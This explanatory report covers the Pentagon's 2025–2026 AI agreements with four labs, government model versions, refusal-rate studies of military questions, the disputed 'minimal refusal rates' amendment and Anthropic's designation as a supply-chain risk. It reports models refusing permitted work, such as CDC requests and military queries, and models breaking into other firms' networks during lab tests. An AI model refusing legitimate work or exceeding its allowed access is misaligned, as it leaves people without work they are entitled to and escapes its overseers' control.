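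Each company agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The shared wording also describes repeated refinement of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, contrasts this with the "firm red lines" on autonomous weapons that OpenAI and Anthropic later claimed. The phrase "autonomous systems" is broad enough to cover weapons, but it can also mean supply drones or software that patches computers, which weakens the contrast.

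The Pentagon could give the labs benchmark datasets for testing models on military tasks. Developers can use a benchmark to find where a model fails, and then work on improving it. But a benchmark loses some of its value as an independent test once developers have it, because they can train their models to do well on it.

The companies could also receive briefings on military missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies", and on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. The word "release" suggests that the briefings might affect when a lab published a model, or in what form, but nothing The Intercept quotes lets the Pentagon order or block a release.

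In return, the labs would report to the Pentagon on model performance, likely applications and future trends, and give feedback on its strategy for adopting AI. Google was to help shape that strategy, explain how adversaries use AI, and lead seminars on responsible use. Some of these meetings would be classified. This gave vendors a say in what their customer should want, which fits Toh and Mullins' description of a military that has lost much of its own technical expertise.

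In tabletop exercises, engineers and policy experts from all four labs would work through simulated scenarios with military staff. Such exercises can reveal a bad assumption with little effort, such as that an officer will have time to check a model's answer during an attack, but they do not measure how often the answer is wrong.

The companies would run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". According to the contracts, the labs are skilled at predicting what the next models will do, and their forecasts will help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce the associated risks.

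### Usage policies, redactions and disputed drafts

OpenAI and Anthropic had both presented their usage policies as part of the deal. The Intercept quotes no clause from the July 2025 agreements that forbids a military use or makes a lab's policy binding on the Pentagon, though the redacted text may contain one. OpenAI could enforce its ban on weapons only if its agreement included such a clause. Otherwise, the ban was a company policy that OpenAI could rewrite, as it had in January 2024. The Pentagon did not publicly object to the policies when it signed.

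The quoted clauses contain equally little about testing. They request information from the companies about model performance but set no standard that a model must meet before military staff rely on it.

Later amendments added tasks whose descriptions the government blacked out, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. In OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, it also blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, so it is unclear whether those contracts include one.

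Some of the released pages may also not be final. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a dispute over one of them, an amendment asking OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept had requested only executed contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the amendment was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and days later said it was not final. OpenAI says it rejected the wording. The government promised to provide the correct document but gave no date.

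The dispute concerns amendments from 2026. The main clauses date from July 2025 and appear in four companies' agreements, so they are unlikely to be stray drafts. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment on their contracts. The Intercept is separately suing OpenAI over copyright, which could bias its interpretation of OpenAI's paperwork but gives no reason to doubt the quotations.

### Do the labs' risk forecasts make anyone safer?

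There is a good case for the forecasting clause. A lab sees what its next model can do months before anyone outside does. If that model is much better at finding software vulnerabilities, the people who defend military networks would benefit from an early warning, which the Pentagon cannot easily get elsewhere.

However, the clause seems to be mainly about what other people might do with AI. Anthropic described its part as helping defence experts "anticipate and mitigate potential adversarial uses of AI". Forecasting how an enemy might use the next Claude is useful, but it reveals very little about whether the current Claude invents details in an intelligence summary, which matters more to anyone who might be misidentified as a target.

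Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the whole arrangement. She told The Intercept that the labs have offered little evidence for their forecasts and emphasise risks that serve their own interests, such as an AI arms race and speculative threats to human existence. She sees a conflict of interest in letting companies report on the dangers of their own products, and wants independent assessment. She also pointed to the companies' recent disclosures that their models had broken into other firms' networks during testing.

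Many AI researchers take existential risk more seriously than Khlaaf does, but her argument does not depend on her view of it. A company that hopes for a production contract has a reason to describe risks that make its product seem important and to play down those that make it seem unreliable. The break-ins happened in the labs' own tests, which supports her doubts about the labs' competence. They are weaker evidence about the labs' honesty, since the companies disclosed them. The forecasts would improve safety if someone independent could check them and an official had to act on them, but the clauses The Intercept quotes include neither requirement.

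After the July awards, DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon's CDAO what it had done to establish that the models could be trusted. An official replied that the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during prototyping and was using "risk management practices", but declined to elaborate. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, called this a missed opportunity. He thought the official should simply have said that the department would work with the companies on testing and evaluation.

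Shanahan criticized the silence about testing but did not claim that none took place. He was happy for staff to experiment, but said that operational use required confidence based on both the companies' results and the government's own tests. Khlaaf went further, arguing that proper evaluation takes much longer than these awards had allowed. She also noted that the department had recently halved its office for operational testing.

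The Pentagon has a reasonable answer to part of this. Prototype agreements are meant for trying something before buying it, and Khlaaf accepts that some experimental projects may not need a formal assessment first. The CDAO had also spent almost 18 months studying generative AI through Task Force Lima, which approved the technology's use in December 2024 with many precautions. But that study covered generative AI in general, not these four companies' latest models. According to the July announcement, the office was also already supplying commercial models to combatant commands and through platforms such as the Maven Smart System, so some military staff were using this kind of model before the new prototypes had produced any results.

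Khlaaf warned that if a model is trained on sensitive military data, people without permission might extract that data by studying the model's answers. Microsoft had avoided this risk in its top-secret GPT-4 system, which read files without learning from them. Anthropic's plan to fine-tune prototypes on Defense Department data brought the risk back, and Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it would separate users with different levels of access.

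Shanahan also wanted to know whether the companies had given the government their model weights, which would let it do far more than send a model questions. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond.

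## June 2025 onward: model versions built for government and their refusals

On 6 June 2025, ten days before the Pentagon signed with OpenAI, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, models it had built only for US national-security customers. Agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). OpenAI, Google and xAI also sell products with "Gov", "Government" or "Mil" in the name. Some products with these names are the public model on different servers, with different login and record-keeping rules. In others, the lab has changed the model itself, including what it will refuse to do.

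### Same model or a different one?

Claude Gov is the clearest example of an altered model. Anthropic says that, compared with the public version, the models refuse less when they work with classified information, understand intelligence and defence documents better, handle more of the languages and dialects that matter for national security, and are better at interpreting complex cybersecurity data. It says it made these changes in response to feedback from its government customers.

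The reduction in Claude Gov's refusals of classified material may be less dramatic than it sounds. If a member of the public pastes in a document marked "Secret", the document has probably leaked, and a model has some reason to refuse. On a classified network, most documents carry such a marking and the reader is allowed to see them, so refusing because of the marking is a mistake. In its announcement, Anthropic mentions only this kind of refusal and does not say how much it was reduced, or whether Claude Gov also refuses less on other subjects, such as weapons.

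*A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary that relies partly on private sources, describes Claude Gov as having a "safety stack" and denies that it was a "helpful only" model, the industry's term for one trained to follow instructions without refusing. Claude Gov still refused some requests. Separate classifiers could block a request or flag it for later analysis, and Anthropic's engineers working with the customer could monitor queries. If this is right, Anthropic could see more of the classified use than a vendor normally can, although thezvi does not know whether the contract guaranteed the engineers' access or the Pentagon merely tolerated it.

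ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI launched in 2025, mainly changes where the data goes and who manages the accounts, not how the model answers. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a customized ChatGPT that runs in Microsoft's Azure cloud, including the part reserved for government, with administrative controls that help agencies meet federal cybersecurity rules. Separately, when OpenAI won its Pentagon contract in June 2025, it said it would build custom models for national security "on a limited basis", as TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* reported.

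Less is known about Gemini for Government and Grok for Government. Google's description of its 2025 Pentagon offer was mostly about chips, cloud hosting and software for building agents, which suggests the ordinary Gemini model with services built around it. xAI advertised custom national-security models from the start. But Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that both companies had accepted the Pentagon's demand to allow all lawful uses and "even removed some model-level restrictions". If so, the military's versions of Gemini and Grok are both altered models. Albergotti relied on unnamed people briefed on the matter, did not say which restrictions were removed, and got no immediate response from the companies.

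### GenAI.mil

Most military staff are likely to encounter these models through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial chatbots on its unclassified systems. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025, with Gemini as the first model. By 18 December, DefenseScoop had reported mixed reactions and many questions from users.

OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join the platform. According to Albergotti, the company had spent months considering whether its employees would accept the deal, because the Pentagon wanted ChatGPT for all lawful uses. OpenAI agreed to that term but supplied the same ChatGPT everyone else uses, with its standard guardrails, so the model could still refuse some uses the contract allowed. This gave OpenAI some protection without adding a clause the Pentagon could object to. However, OpenAI had designed those guardrails for the general public,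 and they might not match what it would want to prevent a military from doing. ChatGPT also lacked clearance for top-secret work, which ruled out many sensitive uses.

ChatGPT and Grok became available on GenAI.mil only around the end of August, more than six months after OpenAI's announcement. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, calls both "government-tuned". That could mean that OpenAI had altered ChatGPT since February, or it could be a loose description of the hosting. OpenAI's military product, ChatGPT Mil, succeeded ChatGPT Gov, but the new name does not show whether the model itself changed.

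Officials who had used the platform spoke to Vincent on condition of anonymity. One used it for "anything I can" and would not look at staff documents that had not been run through AI at least once, partly to make staff learn. Another, who paid for Claude at home, could do in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems, and complained that GenAI.mil offered no way to connect other software to the models, build agents or use the chatbot inside an email inbox. But the GenAI.mil task force had taught sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents in July, so some users may have tools that others lack.

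Neither official complained about refusals. Two conversations at a defence-industry conference are weak evidence about such a large platform, but they suggest that missing features may slow ordinary office work more than refusals do.

### Why the Pentagon wants fewer refusals

Part of the Pentagon's objection is political. In a speech on 12 January 2026, Hegseth defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" systems used securely and within the law, and said, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." According to LexBlog's legal analysis of the department's AI strategy from that month, the department also wanted models free of "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with their answers, and without usage-policy limits beyond those in statute.

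Refusals are also a practical problem for the military, regardless of anyone's politics, because much of its work involves violence. A soldier who asks how a terrorist group builds roadside bombs may need the answer to survive a patrol, but a model trained to be careful with the public may treat the question as a threat. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes. That response is sensible for an anonymous member of the public but useless to an air planner whose job is to rank targets.

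FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tried to measure how often this happens. US Army veterans, led by one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 realistic questions that military users might commonly ask and an AI model might consider unsafe. The researchers put the questions to 31 public models. They counted a reply as a refusal if it cited safety or policy, and as a deflection if it avoided the question by speaking generally or changing the subject. Blank replies probably came from classifiers running outside the model. The table shows the results for some models from the four labs, leaving out the few cases in which a model lacked the information to answer.

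| Model (FitzGerald and colleagues) | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
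| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.5% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The veterans looked for questions that models would probably refuse, so GPT-5.2's 95% refusal rate is much higher than it would be for soldiers' everyday requests, most of which are about paperwork. FitzGerald and most likely all of the colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models and benefits if ordinary ones look unsuitable. They may also have missed some evasions, since they closely examined only replies that contained a phrase such as "I can't". They tested commercial versions, not Claude Gov or any other model a lab had made for government.

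The differences between models are still informative because every model faced the same questions. Among the four labs' models, OpenAI's refused most often, and Amazon's Nova models refused about as often as OpenAI's. Grok 4.1 Fast came close with its reasoning mode on but refused only half as often with it off, so a refusal rate depends on settings as well as on the maker's policies. Training a model for military work does not necessarily reduce its refusals, even if it learns much more about military affairs. EdgeRunner's 20B model, built from an open OpenAI model and tuned for military work, refused 96.7% of the questions, against 97.0% for the original.

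*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found almost no refusals when it gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics regulations. No model refused more than 1.7% of them. One question asks what limits an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. (The expected harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and the attackers must take feasible precautions.) The researchers had removed violent content, and explaining a rule is an easier request than helping with an attack, so this result and the EdgeRunner one can both be right.

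Johns and colleagues argue that even rare refusals matter because they tend to occur on consequential subjects, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees. Words like "engage" or "hostile intent" sometimes seem to have triggered a refusal even though the question was about obeying the rules. But their results suggest that wrong answers are the bigger problem. The best models averaged 95.4% correct and the worst 81.1%, and even the best gave wrong answers more often than any model refused. Users who get a refusal at least know to look elsewhere, but a confident mistake about the law of war gives them no such warning.

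### What a lower refusal rate gives up

A lab usually cannot read the logs or suspend a user on a classified network, so the restrictions trained into the weights are the only ones sure to come with the model. If those restrictions are removed, a use limit depends almost entirely on the customer's willingness to follow it. Removing them also weakens protection against misuse the Pentagon itself would want to stop, such as an employee seeking help with a biological weapon or a spy using a stolen copy.

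Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer who criticized the labs' risk forecasts, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards on the model being used". That is the worst case, since a lab could instead remove only the refusals caused by classified markings or battlefield vocabulary and keep those for biological weapons. A target for the refusal rate does not distinguish between these kinds of refusal, because the rate falls by the same amount whether the model stops refusing a question about bomb disposal or a request to help hide a massacre.

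Refusals are a crude safeguard, though. A model cannot check who is asking or what they will do with the answer, and a user can divide a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. Refusals are not legal judgments either, and a model that gets one in twenty questions about the law of war wrong should not decide alone which orders are lawful. Khlaaf also worries that private companies make decisions in warfare that are the state's responsibility, including decisions about guardrails.

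Agreeing to all lawful uses may legally limit a vendor's ability to keep refusals in its models. According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic negotiations cared about the wording because they believed such a clause would bar Anthropic from building safeguards that refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests, unless the contract made an exception. thezvi adds that this belief may be mistaken. OpenAI's GenAI.mil deal appears to be a test case, since the company accepted the clause and kept the public ChatGPT's guardrails, apparently without the Pentagon calling that a breach.

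There is little public evidence that refusals obstructed military work before they became a subject of dispute. thezvi wrote in March 2026 that nobody had claimed Claude Gov refused a request it should have accepted, although refusals later came up in court.

### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

The disputed document that The Intercept obtained is amendment P00003 to OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. It would require OpenAI to deliver, among other things, "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". It defines mission models as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". It does not specify what the problem sets are or which requests the models should stop refusing.

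OpenAI and the government signed a second document on 6 February 2026, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003. Together, the two documents seem to show that OpenAI promised the Pentagon a model that rarely refuses requests.

OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the released document appeared to be an earlier draft that the department proposed before OpenAI gave feedback. "We rejected that language," he said, and the department agreed to take it out. He also said OpenAI had never agreed to contract language requiring minimal refusal rates.

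The government's account changed several times. The Justice Department lawyer handling the lawsuit first confirmed that the document was the signed and executed contract. Within hours of The Intercept contacting OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Emil Michael, then called The Intercept. He spoke of "stray voltage or wires crossing" and suggested that the document might be a draft, but he was not sure what it was or why the Pentagon had released it. He promised a full explanation and later stopped answering. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. Finally, a Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase does not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

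The signatures of 6 February show that the parties agreed to some version of P00003, but not which one, so they do not settle who is right. HigherGov's procurement record of the extended award does not include the wording either. In favour of the draft explanation, negotiators routinely exchange drafts, and OpenAI's denial is specific enough for the executed contract to disprove it. Against it, The Intercept had asked the Pentagon to leave drafts out, nobody had marked the document as one, and a government lawyer vouched for it before OpenAI became involved. Bliss's statement is also narrower than Evans's, because it would be true even if an earlier amendment had contained the phrase and a later one had replaced it.

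The draft explanation is somewhat more likely, mainly because a flat denial would be a foolish risk for OpenAI with the real contract due for release. A lawyer relying on the Pentagon's files could also easily have made an early mistake. But only the executed P00003 can prove this explanation, and the government had not produced that document when The Intercept published its account.

Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked the company to change how its model behaves and stated no exceptions. OpenAI says it refused and still got the contract. This is slight evidence that in February 2026 a vendor could keep control over its model's behaviour, at least if it asked for the change in private.

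The agreement of 27 February, which opened classified networks to OpenAI, keeps the task under the same heading, about testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. The final wording might require a particular refusal rate, a milder standard or no standard.

Evans said separately that OpenAI's tools refuse uses that cross its publicly announced red lines. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the limits OpenAI published in July 2026 rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". OpenAI could keep all these promises with a model that refuses requests in those three areas and almost nowhere else.

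### Which safety documents apply?

A system card reports a model's test results at release. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec describe the character and behaviour each company wants its models to have, including when they should refuse. The labs' safety frameworks deal with dangerous capabilities. The public model's documents should mostly still apply to a wrapper such as ChatGPT Gov. Whether they apply to an altered model depends on what the company changed and whether it tested the model again, since further training can change behaviour that the original tests measured.

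Anthropic says Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". The announcement gives no test results and does not name the public model from which Anthropic developed Claude Gov. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution may not fully apply to Claude Gov, because the company wrote it for its general-access models and acknowledged that some specialized models do not fully fit it. Reason's *Pentagon Awards up to $200 Million to AI Companies* had already criticized Anthropic after the 2025 awards for not disclosing the modified constitutions of its government models, and xAI for documenting little about how it shaped Grok.

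Knowing the underlying model would also help determine whether Anthropic's published usage exceptions for intelligence agencies covered Claude Gov, since they apply only to models at AI Safety Level 2. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter Level 3 two weeks before it announced Claude Gov. If Anthropic built a Claude Gov model from Opus 4, the exceptions would not have covered that model, though an individual contract could have addressed this. Anthropic has since rewritten its safety framework as version 3.0.

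A Mission Model with minimal refusals would probably conflict with parts of OpenAI's Model Spec, which requires models to decline certain requests. It could also affect how OpenAI meets its Preparedness Framework. Removing refusals does not make a model more knowledgeable, but where OpenAI counts refusals among the safeguards that make a capable model acceptable to deploy, a version without them would need other safeguards, such as classifiers on the classified network and people there who act on the alerts.

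OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* promises cleared engineers to help the government, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". These researchers could test the version the military uses but could not publish classified findings.

The remaining evidence is published measurements, and both refusal studies tested models that anyone can buy. Comparing Claude Gov with its public parent on the EdgeRunner questions would resolve much of the argument about refusals without having to reveal military secrets. The labs could also publish refusal rates for government versions, broken down by subject, to show whether a model had become easier to use with classified papers or easier to misuse.

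The government has started to ask vendors for more information about their models, for its own use. *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), which relies on DefenseScoop for the templates' contents, reports that the Pentagon issued them on 20 October 2026 to enforce the White House's rules against ideological bias in AI. Vendors must supply enough documentation for the department to judge whether a model complies. Under the White House memo behind the templates, a company that resells someone else's model may have to reveal the fine-tuning, classifiers, filters and hidden instructions it has added. That would help a buyer tell whether the reseller changed the model itself or only added filters and instructions around it. But the memo exempts national-security systems and only encourages agencies to apply its rules to them where practicable.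 DefenseScoop did not report how the Pentagon's templates treat those systems.

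## January to March 2026: the demand for all lawful uses and the break with Anthropic

Anthropic's break with the Pentagon began in autumn 2025, when the two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. Pentagon negotiators told the company to remove its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Judge Rita Lin issued the order on 27 August 2026 in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her account of the negotiations is firmer evidence than either side's press statements because it relies almost entirely on undisputed facts.

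Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) alleges that the demand at first covered only GenAI.mil and later widened to every present and future deployment of Claude. That would include the classified networks, where the military was already using Claude through Palantir and other partners under terms that restricted its use.

### Hegseth's January memo

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the same demand of every AI vendor in an AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The memo was one of three issued that day, and Hegseth followed them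 with a speech on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

Most of the memo is about speed. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for buying them. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". By "alignment" he probably meant how reliably a model does what people intend, which is the usual meaning in AI, though he could have meant agreement between military offices.

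The memo therefore both removed the vendors' limits and loosened some of the department's own checks. The second change weakens the usual answer to vendors worried about autonomous weapons, which is that the military will test the systems itself.

### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

Anthropic had already conceded more than its public documents suggested. Its published exceptions for government customers covered foreign intelligence analysis, but by January 2026 its terms for Pentagon work also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. During the talks it agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon was asking to change the existing arrangement, and the government did not dispute that both restrictions had always been in the terms for Pentagon work.

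From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Lin describes the exchange but does not reproduce a complete draft from either side. The Pentagon's key phrase was "all lawful uses", without exceptions.

Anthropic's wording varies across documents. Lin writes of "lethal autonomous warfare", and the complaint adds "without human oversight". In his public statement, Amodei wrote of "fully autonomous weapons", which he defined as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate choosing and attacking targets. These definitions do not cover the same weapons. If a drone picks its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it, Amodei's definition probably excludes it, but "lethal autonomous warfare" might not. None of these documents specifies how many Americans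 the government would have to watch for surveillance to count as "mass". The contract drafts may have been more precise.

The two sides also disagreed about how exceptions would work. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. He later cited this as proof that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy. Both may be describing the same offer, since Anthropic could see a phone call as flexibility while an officer in the middle of an attack would see it as asking a company for permission.

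In an email on 15 January, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail and were not meant to second-guess military expertise. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

By then both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democratic governments, and discussed them with the *New York Times* on 12 February. Michael called Anthropic's limits "not democratic". According to the complaint, an unnamed official told Axios that the department would make the company "pay a price for forcing our hand".

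### The question about Caracas

In early January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Fox News reported on 16 February that questions about the raid had led the Pentagon to review Anthropic as a possible supply-chain risk. Michael repeated the complaint in March, when he wrote that Anthropic's leadership had questioned, during active military operations, a use of Claude that its contract clearly permitted.

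In a later court declaration, Michael explained that he meant a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a company that supplies software for military operations. Lin calls this the "Operation Incident" but does not name the operation, so the link to Caracas is based on press reports. The government's record does not show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality, Claude's ability to do the job or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use. Neither side disputes that, before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use.

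The question alone is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. Anthropic could not see classified use for itself, and it could have asked because it had a moral objection or because it wanted to know whether its product had worked. The Pentagon had some reason to worry that a supplier who asked about one operation might try to obstruct another, but this was one remark to a third party, and there is no evidence that it delayed or changed anything.

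### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

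He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as indispensable. A government could coherently hold both views, but it would then want to secure its supply of Claude, and the designation would cut that supply off. The complaint quotes a senior Pentagon official who told NBC News that Hegseth would carry out both threats.

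Hegseth never carried out the threat to invoke the Defense Production Act, so no court had to decide whether the Act could override a vendor's conditions of sale.

Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He said he would prefer to keep serving the military with the two limits in place, and that Claude would remain available on Anthropic's proposed terms for as long as the department needed it.

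### The president's order and the designation

Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, Trump wrote on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the transition.

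Hegseth posted his own decision on X at 5:14 p.m., directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declaring that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Taken literally, the post would have forced Amazon, which hosts Claude and sells cloud services to the Pentagon, to stop doing one or the other. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks.

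Other agencies quickly followed Trump's order. The General Services Administration, which buys software for the whole government, suspended Claude on its AI platform the same day. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile paused work that used the company's models.

The formal designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It arrived on the evening of 4 March, in a letter dated the day before, and relied on a law Congress wrote to protect military computer systems from sabotage by adversaries. The letter excluded Anthropic from supplying national-security systems. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, interpreted it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Microsoft's lawyers also concluded that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic on non-defence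 projects. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the president's and the department's direction and look for other suppliers, according to *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026).

The letter did not explain the risk. Michael had given the reasons in a four-page memo of 2 March, which Anthropic saw only after it sued. He wrote that the dispute had begun as a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" and had become an unacceptable threat as the talks went on. He said Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought a role in approving operations, used the negotiations for publicity and questioned the use of its technology in an operation. He also raised the technical concern that Anthropic might tamper with Claude, which became central to the lawsuits.

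On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The designation letter reached Anthropic that evening. The next day Michael announced on X that there was no active negotiation, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reported. Lin found it difficult to reconcile the email with Michael's description of Anthropic as hostile. Michael may have wanted a deal while the designation went ahead as leverage. That would explain the email, but the law is not meant to provide leverage in negotiations.

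Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March the US District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures in its *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), which did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. In August Judge Lin ruled the measures unlawful.

Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, and Bloomberg Government put the company's annual revenue at almost $20 billion, so Anthropic could easily have survived losing the contract. The possible loss of other customers was a much more serious threat. Within days, dozens of companies had contacted Anthropic for clarity, some of them about their right to end their contracts. According to the complaint, hundreds of millions of dollars in near-term revenue were at risk.

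Hegseth tried to stop thousands of other buyers from dealing with Anthropic, which brought the government closer to partial nationalization than it had come with any lab before. But Anthropic kept its two limits, so he did not gain the decision-making power he wanted.

### The department's case

The Pentagon denied that it was fighting for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Officials said that all its uses would be lawful and that private companies could not dictate how the government used technology in war, according to OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026). In a statement on 5 March, the department said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command".

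There is a serious democratic argument for the demand. Voters elect the president and Congress, who make the laws on war and surveillance and can lose office over them, but nobody elected Amodei. A vendor that bans a lawful use overrides a choice that belongs to elected officials, and it can change its rules at any time, as OpenAI did with its military ban in January 2024. If every supplier set its own limits, a commander would need to know whose model was inside each tool before using it. People who like Anthropic's two limits might object if a company refused to let its software be used to defend a particular ally.

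The department was also concerned that a tool might fail when troops needed it. The military used Claude inside the Maven Smart System, including in the Iran campaign that began just after the break. A general rule can also forbid uses that nobody wants to ban. Missile-defence systems may have to fire before a person can approve each shot, and in late February Anthropic had to clarify that the military could use Claude for missile defence. In 2025 Claude also caused problems by refusing some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign of malice or negligence.

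However, the two disputed limits were clauses in a contract. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them through the technology and could not directly see how the department used Claude, so the limits could not make a system stop working during a battle. They could make a contractor or a military lawyer hesitate, or give Anthropic grounds to end the contract later. Those effects could hinder the department, but much less than its language suggested. The fear of a sudden failure makes more sense for refusals trained into the model, which the government could test for beforehand.

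The department's argument also does not justify the designation. If the military cannot accept a vendor's terms, it should buy from someone else, which Amodei agreed was its right. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Bloomberg Government that the designation power was meant for problems such as spying by Chinese companies, not for contract disputes with American ones.

### Anthropic's case

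Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons is mainly about reliability. A language model samples its answers from probabilities, so it may respond differently to the same prompt, and it can state false information confidently. The risk increases when a model takes a series of actions without supervision. A reader may notice an invented detail in a report, but nobody can correct a mistaken strike. Anthropic had neither trained nor tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare.

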